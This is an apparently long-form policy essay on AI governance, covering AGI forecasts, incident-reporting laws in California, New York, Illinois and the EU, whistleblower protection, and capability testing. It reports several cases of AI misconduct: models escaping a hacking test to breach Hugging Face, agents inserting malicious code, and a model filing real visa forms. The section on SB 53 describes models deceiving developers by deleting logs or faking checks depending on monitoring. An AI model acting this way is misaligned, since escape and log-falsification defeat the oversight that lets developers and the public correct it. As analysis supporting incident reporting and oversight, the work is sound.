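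The forecast about strong AGI has not been proven wrong, since 2029 is still ahead, but one side no longer believes it. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, so they had agreed "only barely". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved a related forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

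The larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's version of their model less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

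Narayanan's position has changed much less. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. When the *AI 2027* group asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. If the CSET workshop were held now, its participants would easily find a strong disagreement about the near future.

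None of the agreed policies depends on AI being bad at science, and most of the reasons for them are at least as strong if progress is faster. Auditors and informed officials are more useful when systems change quickly, and an alarm for secret progress matters more if such progress is close. Faster progress is a bigger problem for the endorsement of spreading AI through the economy, because the six imagined that industries would hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that the systems were reliable. If AI went from assisting experts to replacing them within a year or two, companies might hand over important decisions before anyone had checked the systems, which the six oppose.

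Faster progress also makes the list look too short to some of the people who signed it. Governments can take years to hire experts and write audit rules, so a programme that would have been ready for strong AGI in 2033 might be late for 2027. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published proposals for pacing AI development in the United States. By November, Lifland and colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They based that call on their new forecast, which Narayanan and Kapoor have given no sign of sharing. But the two had already given a practical reason to start with the shorter list, whichever forecast is right. They wrote in 2025 that even the easy policies will be very hard to put into practice, and that if people can't manage those, there is little hope for radical ones.

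### Critics whom neither side represents

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not AI sceptics, so an agreement between them and the *AI 2027* group does not include sceptics such as Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) argues that "doomers" vastly exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But Watters also rejects the word "normal", because it presents AI as the next step in a progress that nobody can refuse. Watters would rather ask who has the power to decide.

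The claim about exaggeration is hard to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. The argument about power doesn't depend on that claim, because people can object to having a technology imposed on them even if it works well. Someone who takes this view has no reason to accept that the spread of AI is generally good. If Watters's view counts as serious, that item isn't a robust measure, even though both groups endorsed it for the same reasons.

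Other critics have also made detailed requests. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. In *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), she recalled showing an AI system a series of photographs of an explosion at an oil storage terminal that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, because its training data leaned towards positive sentiment. She told the senators that developers were building something that "could never truly understand human life" and overlooking the harm it could do.

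Mitchell's proposals would make sense to someone who rejected that statement. Mitchell asked for public money to study how training data affects a model's behaviour, and for more support for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that develops standards for measuring and testing AI. Companies would have to document their data and research foreseeable harms before building a system. They would also have to show that the system treats different groups fairly, and outside auditors could check whether they had complied. Mitchell also asked for stronger protections for whistleblowers, calling the existing ones "virtually meaningless" because American employers can usually dismiss a worker without giving the real reason.

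Much of this matches the joint essay, which also calls for documentation, independent audits, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government. Mitchell's other requests, which don't appear in the essay, include labels on AI-generated media, payment and credit for people whose work companies use as training data, and a way for people harmed by AI to seek redress. The essay also calls for alignment research and an alarm for secret progress, which Mitchell's testimony doesn't mention. A sceptic could still accept the alarm with few drawbacks, since it wouldn't go off if the feared progress never came.

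Mitchell went further and argued that the solutions to current harms and to existential risk are "largely the same". Mitchell reasoned that a model is most likely to do something, such as activating weapons and lying about it, when its training data contains similar material. Researchers could therefore run controlled experiments to find out which data leads to which behaviour, and repeat them as models grow. But developers also train models by rewarding results, and a model can learn a rewarded trick that no document describes, so controlling the data may not be enough to control the model. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models produce things unlike anything in their data. The experiments would be useful on either view because they would help to show how often models do so.

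### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do but disagree about why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, hoping to bring together researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about more distant dangers. A campaign against AI-generated disinformation, for example, could appeal to both, because a society that can't tell what is true will handle any later crisis badly. Stix and Maas credit agreements of this kind with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

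Stix and Maas set two conditions for using an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. The disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because no answer is in sight or because people lack the time to argue it through, and they must share a practical problem that needs urgent attention. The dispute about grounded understanding meets the first condition, since some sceptics would accept no test result as proof. Many disputes about what models can do don't meet it, because a test could settle them, and running the test is better than setting the dispute aside. Stix and Maas admit that people also disagree about whether AI policy is urgent, and a person who thinks it can wait has less reason to set the argument aside.

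The case for unity draws on three historical examples. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California, agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA and encouraged an open public debate. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems focused on concrete goals and helped bring about the treaty of 1972. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 entrenched a caricature of the field, and researchers missed a chance to get politicians involved in developing it responsibly. These cases make it plausible that a united group has more influence, but three chosen examples can't establish how much unity contributed to each outcome.

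Stix and Maas also write that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where the agreement ends. For example, the two sides might stop agreeing that AI must not control critical systems just when that rule mattered most. If a developer produced strong evidence that a new system was aligned, the *AI 2027* group might let it make important decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI will remain a job for people.

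People who agree on a policy may also stop arguing too early, when further argument might have led them all to prefer a different one. The six have partly guarded against this by continuing to work together on measurements that would show which of their two futures is arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform the economy.

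The last danger is vagueness. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme with named safety tests with the principle that developers should ensure responsible development, which commits people to almost nothing. Parts of the joint essay are fairly concrete, such as the demand that independent auditors evaluate frontier models during and at the end of training. Other parts, such as "Diffusion of AI into the economy is generally good", don't tell an official what to do.

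### When the same word means different things

People who all ask for "transparency" may want incompatible things, an objection that Mitchell's testimony partly supports. Mitchell explained that transparency about training data can mean anything from showing details to a few trusted people under a confidentiality agreement to publishing everything. Mitchell advised regulators not to get drawn into arguing about full publication when limited disclosure would solve the problem.

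The joint essay calls instead for the public to be told quickly about the latest capabilities, the rules that companies try to instil in their models, and the companies' control techniques and safety incidents. A company could publish all of this without revealing what data it used, or give auditors a complete account of its data while hiding how much of its research is now done by AI.

Anthropic's dealings with METR show why it matters whether evidence is disclosed to the public or only to trusted outsiders. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the METR report and then redacted what METR called its most useful evidence, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Trusted outsiders had seen the evidence, which is the limited kind of disclosure Mitchell described, but Anthropic did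 not make it public as the joint essay asks. Salvaggio doubts the claims about self-improving AI, while Lifland and colleagues based their new forecast largely on this report. Both would need the redacted evidence to check who is right.

The word "audit" is just as ambiguous. Mitchell wants auditors to check, among other things, whether a company has respected copyright and tested its product on different groups of people. The six want auditors to evaluate a frontier model's safety while the developer is still training it. The two kinds of audit require different skills and access.

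The objection shows that a shared word is poor evidence of agreement, but it doesn't show that the demands conflict. A law could require both kinds of audit and both kinds of disclosure, though this would cost more than either alone and might lose some supporters. A written proposal stating who must disclose what, to whom and by when would let each party be asked again whether they support it. Protection for whistleblowers would probably keep its support, because both sides benefit when an employee reports a concealed danger, whether that is a discriminatory product or an uncontrollable one.

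### Common ground in Washington

American policy institutes have made similar attempts, mostly among people concerned with national security. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a meeting of experts and policymakers, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could pose serious economic and security risks, although they considered the timing uncertain and the concept of AGI contested. They could agree because they expected the risks to grow with the systems' abilities rather than begin at a single milestone. However, Foster and Lieu are both Democrats, so their attendance isn't evidence of agreement between the parties.

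RAND, which developed Robust Decision Making, has published several proposals on AI. Its *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders to prepare for sudden events whether they are "bullish or bearish" about the technology. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible national strategies and end with several "no-regret" steps that could serve as a foundation.

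Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes". Their strategy would make the country's AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled military threats from adversaries, without racing towards advanced AI or restricting progress. Americans who disagree about timelines could support this, but adversaries and people who oppose military uses of AI probably would not.

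*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, favours pacing the automation of AI research but acknowledges that the benefits might not outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulated badly. It therefore looks for preparations that would make pacing possible later, and it would target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. People who disagree about pacing could support these preparations if they cost little and didn't commit the government to using them.

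In the broadest proposal, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people "meaningful agency" and enough stability between rival powers to develop that way of living. In an introduction for Chinese readers from Fudan University, which has the same title, Yuan (2026) highlights that the United States and China both have an interest in remaining able to determine their own futures. Few people in either country would object to that goal, but the *AI 2027* group could cite "meaningful agency" to argue for a pause, Narayanan and Kapoor for ordinary regulation, and Watters for the right to refuse AI altogether.

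## Reporting incidents and protecting those who report them

A rule for reporting incidents is easier to define than a goal such as "meaningful agency", because it has to specify who must report what to whom, and by when. People on every side of the debate also have a reason to want such a rule. Those who think AI systems are brittle want to know how often they fail, and those who expect the systems to pursue unintended aims want to see the early signs.

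Incident reports can also help settle parts of the dispute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to California's AI safety law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Incident reports ease this dilemma a little because each one adds to public knowledge of how AI systems fail.

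### The aviation model

The usual model for incident reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, which grew out of a preventable crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

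The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports, usually about near misses. NASA's analysts read them, call the reporter if they need more detail, and remove names and other identifying facts. They alert the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards, publish a monthly newsletter and maintain a database that anyone can search.

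The FAA doesn't use incident reports to punish the people who file them, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates the causes of accidents and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine anyone.

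### From an event to a shared lesson

A similar system for AI would need to define, detect, report and investigate incidents, then share the lessons with other developers, and AI is behind aviation at every one of these stages.

The definition of an incident determines what people look for. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that existing definitions differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that lead to actual harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If a hospital chatbot recommended a fatal dose and a nurse noticed in time, this would be an incident under the database's definition but not the OECD's.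 There is also no agreement on how to count repeated failures, such as whether the same model recommending the same dose in a thousand hospitals is one incident or a thousand.

Failures are easier to detect in aviation, where a crew usually knows when it has had a near miss, than in AI, where a system can fail without anyone noticing. Developers therefore run automatic filters on their models' inputs and outputs, pass suspicious exchanges to slower, more thorough checks, and periodically search their stored logs. These methods miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The evidence can also be scattered among the developer, the cloud provider and the company that built the final product, so none of them sees the whole failure.

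Incident reporting in aviation and AI differs mainly in who files the report. In aviation, the person who made or saw the mistake reports it and receives the protection. AI laws mostly put the duty on the company. Its managers decide whether an event must be reported, and the company may lose customers if they decide it must.

Investigators then need records of the model's instructions, the tools and permissions it had, what it did with them, and who approved the arrangement. Much of this is lost unless the developer decides in advance to keep it, and keeping it can intrude on users' privacy. AI also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate incidents.

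The last stage failed in 1974, when United's warning did not go beyond the company. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although collecting them is a normal part of detection in mature high-risk industries. A developer that discovers a weakness in its testing environment can fix it and tell nobody, even if its competitors use the same design.

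### What the laws require

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that required incident reports for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Three American states have since passed laws of their own. California came first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

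1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

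"Catastrophic risk" has a high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

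The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies these definitions almost word for word. An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day largely does the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party Audits* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the Act. The amended text uses California's threshold.

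The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Both sets of rules concern a "serious incident", meaning one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition leaves out near misses, but it doesn't require a minimum number of victims or a billion dollars in damage.

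| Law | Trigger | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | None in the Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
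| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in urgent cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
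| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | As in California | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |

A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. Suppose engineers find strong signs of an incident on a Monday and take two weeks to confirm it. In New York, the company would have to report by Thursday if the signs were strong enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, the company could wait until 29 days after that Monday to report if it claimed to have "discovered" the incident only when the engineers confirmed it.

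The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of incident reports for high-risk systems. When the Commission published the draft, it expected the rules to apply from August 2026 (*AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). For general-purpose models, the phrase "without undue delay" does not set a specific deadline. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to compliance, gives companies that sign it two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

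Most countries have nothing so developed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. About a quarter of them, according to its detailed results, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. About two-thirds had such arrangements for spotting and monitoring signs of risk. Many governments can therefore notice a problem but have no settled way of passing on what they learn. The 24 countries aren't a representative sample, and the assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

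### The breach of Hugging Face

The first prominent test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to the EU's AI Office, as Herbosch (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

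California had a reporting law in force, but state officials said the breach did not meet its threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's wording makes their conclusion understandable. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and compromising a company's servers falls far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires deception aimed at the developer instead of harm, and a model can break out of a test environment through a software flaw without deceiving anyone.

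This gap was partly deliberate. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Governor Gavin Newsom had also vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Herbosch concludes that the breach was reportable in the EU. The obvious difference is the EU's lower threshold. Serious harm to property can be enough there, whatever the sum, and the Code of Practice names serious cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One possible reason is that the AI Act excludes research and testing on models not yet on the market. A company could argue that an unreleased model's escape from a test is part of that testing, even though the people whose servers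 it damages are not involved in the research.

None of these laws required an independent outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers, which would have been the most useful steps after the Hugging Face breach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out both gaps in the EU's rules. The investigations of the breach were voluntary. They produced some concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open.

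GovAI lists other recent cases, including one in which AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and the developers themselves made such events public, and none came to light through the reporting laws.

Anthropic has also disclosed that a model filed visa forms during testing. An unwanted form is unlikely to injure anyone, so a rule limited to serious harm would probably not cover this event. But a model that can send a real form during a test might also be able to send a real payment or order chemicals, and other developers would benefit from knowing how the test allowed it. Aviation's system collects near misses of this kind. GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

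SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The summary reflects the company's own judgment, so if the company underestimates the risk, the state will receive an underestimate. Reports of near misses would give officials something to check the assessment against.

The federal government responded with investigations and a safety framework. Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2 October 2026) that companies had begun work on adopting the framework, which President Donald Trump laid out, and that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers. Because the framework relies on companies to regulate themselves, it is no substitute for a legal duty to report.

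A federal reporting standard could replace part of the state rules. California and New York can both accept compliance with federal requirements or guidance on incident reporting if those are at least substantially equivalent to their own. New York would also require developers to send it copies of the federal reports, but California's statute doesn't, so California could miss incidents that companies reported only to the federal government.

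### What counts as deception by a model

Most of these triggers are clearly independent of the dispute about understanding. People can establish that a patient has died, that a power grid has failed or that someone has copied a model's weights without any theory of what goes on inside the model. The fourth category in SB 53, a model that "uses deceptive techniques", is more difficult because the phrase, like "lied", normally implies an intention to mislead.

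If the phrase required a real intention, a company's duty to report would depend on whether it believed that models have intentions. A developer convinced that they don't could conclude that it would never have such an incident, while another developer with the same logs might report one every week.

One way around this is already in SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk covers conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". An official can apply that clause without deciding whether a machine can have a guilty mind. Similarly, biologists write that an orchid deceives wasps by resembling a female wasp. They are describing what the resemblance does and why it persists, and readers don't take them to mean that the flower has a plan.

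On a behavioural reading, a developer could ask these questions about a suspected case:

1. Did the model create a false or incomplete record of what it had done, for example by deleting log entries or reporting a check it had not run?
2. Did this weaken one of the developer's controls or hide something from its monitoring?
3. Did the behaviour depend on the monitoring, so that it became more or less common when the monitoring changed?
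4. Did it happen outside a test designed to produce it?
5. Did it show that a catastrophe had become materially more likely?

The third question isn't in the statute, but it serves much the same purpose as intention in a human case. A storage fault that wipes a log at random would satisfy the first two conditions, but nobody would call it deception. If the log entries vanish mainly when they would have revealed a forbidden action, chance is a poor explanation. Investigators can often check for this pattern by running the model again with the monitoring switched on and off. Both sides can agree that the pattern exists even if they explain it differently.

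A court might still read the words differently, because "to subvert" suggests a purpose. New York might be able to settle the matter before any case reaches a judge, using the section of its statute on rulemaking authority. Investigators will also encounter events they can't reproduce. The laws in New York and California let a developer amend a report, so a company can describe what it saw within the deadline and add an explanation later.

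The fifth question is harder to separate from the dispute over understanding. Answering it requires a judgment about how dangerous the model is, and someone who considers catastrophe far-fetched will rarely conclude that an event made it materially more likely. Regulators could reduce this problem by considering what the model had access to. Falsifying a log would then qualify if the model could reach its own weights, other companies' servers or laboratory equipment, but not if it was just sorting photographs. Regulators could also follow GovAI's advice on near misses and require a short report of such behaviour however small the danger seemed.

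The cost of reporting is also reasonable under each view. California's form has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. If AI proves fairly harmless, companies will seldom have to fill it in. Monitoring and investigation are the expensive parts, but a company that sells an unreliable product has commercial reasons to pay for some of both.

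### Protection for employees who speak up

A company can avoid reporting an event by deciding that it doesn't count as an incident. Its employees may be the only other people who know about the event, which is why Mitchell and the joint essay both call for whistleblower protection.

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a danger. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on transparency and reporting. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear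 and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without the report.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for senior people to claim later that they didn't know.

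The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes a safety team but not most engineers. Legislators removed protection for contractors when they amended the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis, although outside contractors may see much of a company's testing. The list of people to whom a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk does not include journalists or outside researchers.

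California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees, but it protects disclosures of legal violations. If an engineer outside the safety team revealed a near miss that fell below the reporting threshold, and the company had broken no rule by keeping quiet about it, the engineer could have no clear protection. The high threshold therefore also weakens protection for employees who might disclose the incidents it excludes.

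Levi and colleagues report that Illinois also bars retaliation against covered employees and requires an anonymous reporting channel. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there have to rely on other laws. The EU's AI Act extends the general Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive also protects self-employed contractors and former workers. But in the EU too, someone who discloses a danger that breaches no rule has a weaker claim to protection.

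### Whether liability discourages honest reports

Companies may hide incidents if disclosing them leads to lawsuits, and OpenAI's experience could encourage this. OpenAI made the Hugging Face breach public, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena soon afterwards and sued in November. He said OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are.

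OpenAI couldn't have counted on secrecy, because Hugging Face had been attacked and had every reason to look for the culprit, so the case is less discouraging than it looks. When a model misbehaves entirely on its developer's own servers, there is no outside victim to investigate, and the fines for concealment are small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

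Suppose that an incident will cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business if it becomes known. If the company reports the incident, it loses $20 million for certain. If it conceals the incident and someone exposes it, the company loses $21 million, including a $1 million fine. A company that cared only about money would report only if it put the chance of exposure above 20/21, or about 95%. Now suppose that the state offers a safe harbour, a promise of lighter treatment for prompt and candid reports, which cuts the cost of reporting to $5 million. The company would then report if it put the chance of exposure above 5/21, or about 24%. Whistleblower protection also encourages reporting, by raising the chance of exposure.

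GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours. Aviation shows that they can work without excusing everything, since its protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. AI laws so far offer little protection of this kind. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company can still be sued over the incident itself. In Illinois, the report goes straight to the attorney general, who enforces the law, whereas under the aviation model it would go to a body with no power to punish.

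The comparison with aviation is limited because a pilot who reports a mistake usually shares the danger with the passengers, while a company can profit from a risk that falls on other people. A safe harbour that shielded a developer from victims' claims would give the developer less reason to be careful. A safer rule would prevent the contents of a report from being used as evidence but let victims prove their case by other means.

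### Noise and secrecy

Another worry is that reports of near misses would bury the serious cases. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automatic monitors already produce more alerts than people can easily check, and one popular model can make the same mistake in millions of conversations. Requiring a full report on each would do more harm than good. In aviation, people who report incidents submit a short account, and experts decide which ones to pursue, which keeps the volume manageable. An AI agency could accept a single monthly entry for a recurring fault and investigate only if the fault spread or became more severe. The agency would need skilled staff, which supports the joint essay's call for technical expertise in government.

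Even when the agencies receive good reports, nobody else may ever see them. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York's new office will do the same from 2028. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but so few companies train frontier models that a detailed summary would often reveal which one it concerned. Other developers might learn nothing from a summary vague enough to prevent this.

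There is good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model broke out of a test could help someone repeat it. But other developers mainly need to know which safeguard failed and how to fix it. An agency could tell them this at once in confidence, and publish a fuller account after everyone has had time to make repairs. Software companies commonly handle newly discovered security flaws this way. GovAI would also require the developer to draw up a plan for fixing the failure, and have someone check that it carried out the plan.

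### Open models and ordinary harms

The American laws concentrate on a few rich companies and very large disasters. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice, or a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because of their race, will never cause 50 casualties in a single incident. People who care most about such harms could reasonably feel that these laws were written to address other people's concerns. The EU's rules for high-risk systems address theirs better, because they cover serious harm to one person's health and breaches of fundamental rights.

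California's legislators acknowledged in their law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and might need further legislation. They encouraged, but did not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Keeping the frontier rules narrow spares small companies the burden and gives officials a manageable number of firms to deal with. Ordinary harms also call for different expertise. The agency that handles medical devices is better placed to judge a diagnostic chatbot than an office set up to watch for rogue models, so it makes sense to have separate reporting systems, as long as the agencies running them share what they find.

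Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to cover. A developer that has released one can't see what people do with it on their own computers, so a duty to report what it discovers will produce few reports. Users, victims and security researchers will be the ones who notice failures, and their reports will often be the only ones officials get. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, and all three states provide a channel for the public; Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the one in Illinois. But officials in California and New York must review developers' reports, while they only "may" review the public's.

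## Testing what AI systems can do and tend to do

Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong, so testers try to find the same faults earlier by giving a model tasks under controlled conditions and recording what it does. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, and a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. Developers need both kinds of result because one model might be able to break into a company's network but never try, while another might cheat constantly on office work but lack the skill to do serious harm.

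### Measuring what a model can do

Testers turn a harm they worry about, such as a model attacking a company without expert help, into a task with a clear end point. In hacking tests, the end point is often obtaining a "flag", a piece of protected data that the model can get only by breaking in, so a program can score the result. Testers give the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts, and they usually switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse.

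The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a test of this kind on three OpenAI models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated business network whose security design had passed a review. The testers had not planted any way in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in. The safeguards were off, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

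Some dangers are too serious to test directly, so testers measure how much a model helps people with a related task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which people had 16 hours to plan work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

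Developers use capability results to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore released the model as Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly groups its tests by the danger threshold each one helps assess.

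None of these decisions requires a view on whether models understand anything. If a program can break into a well-defended network, the network's owner has a problem whether the program reasoned its way in or recombined attacks from its training data.

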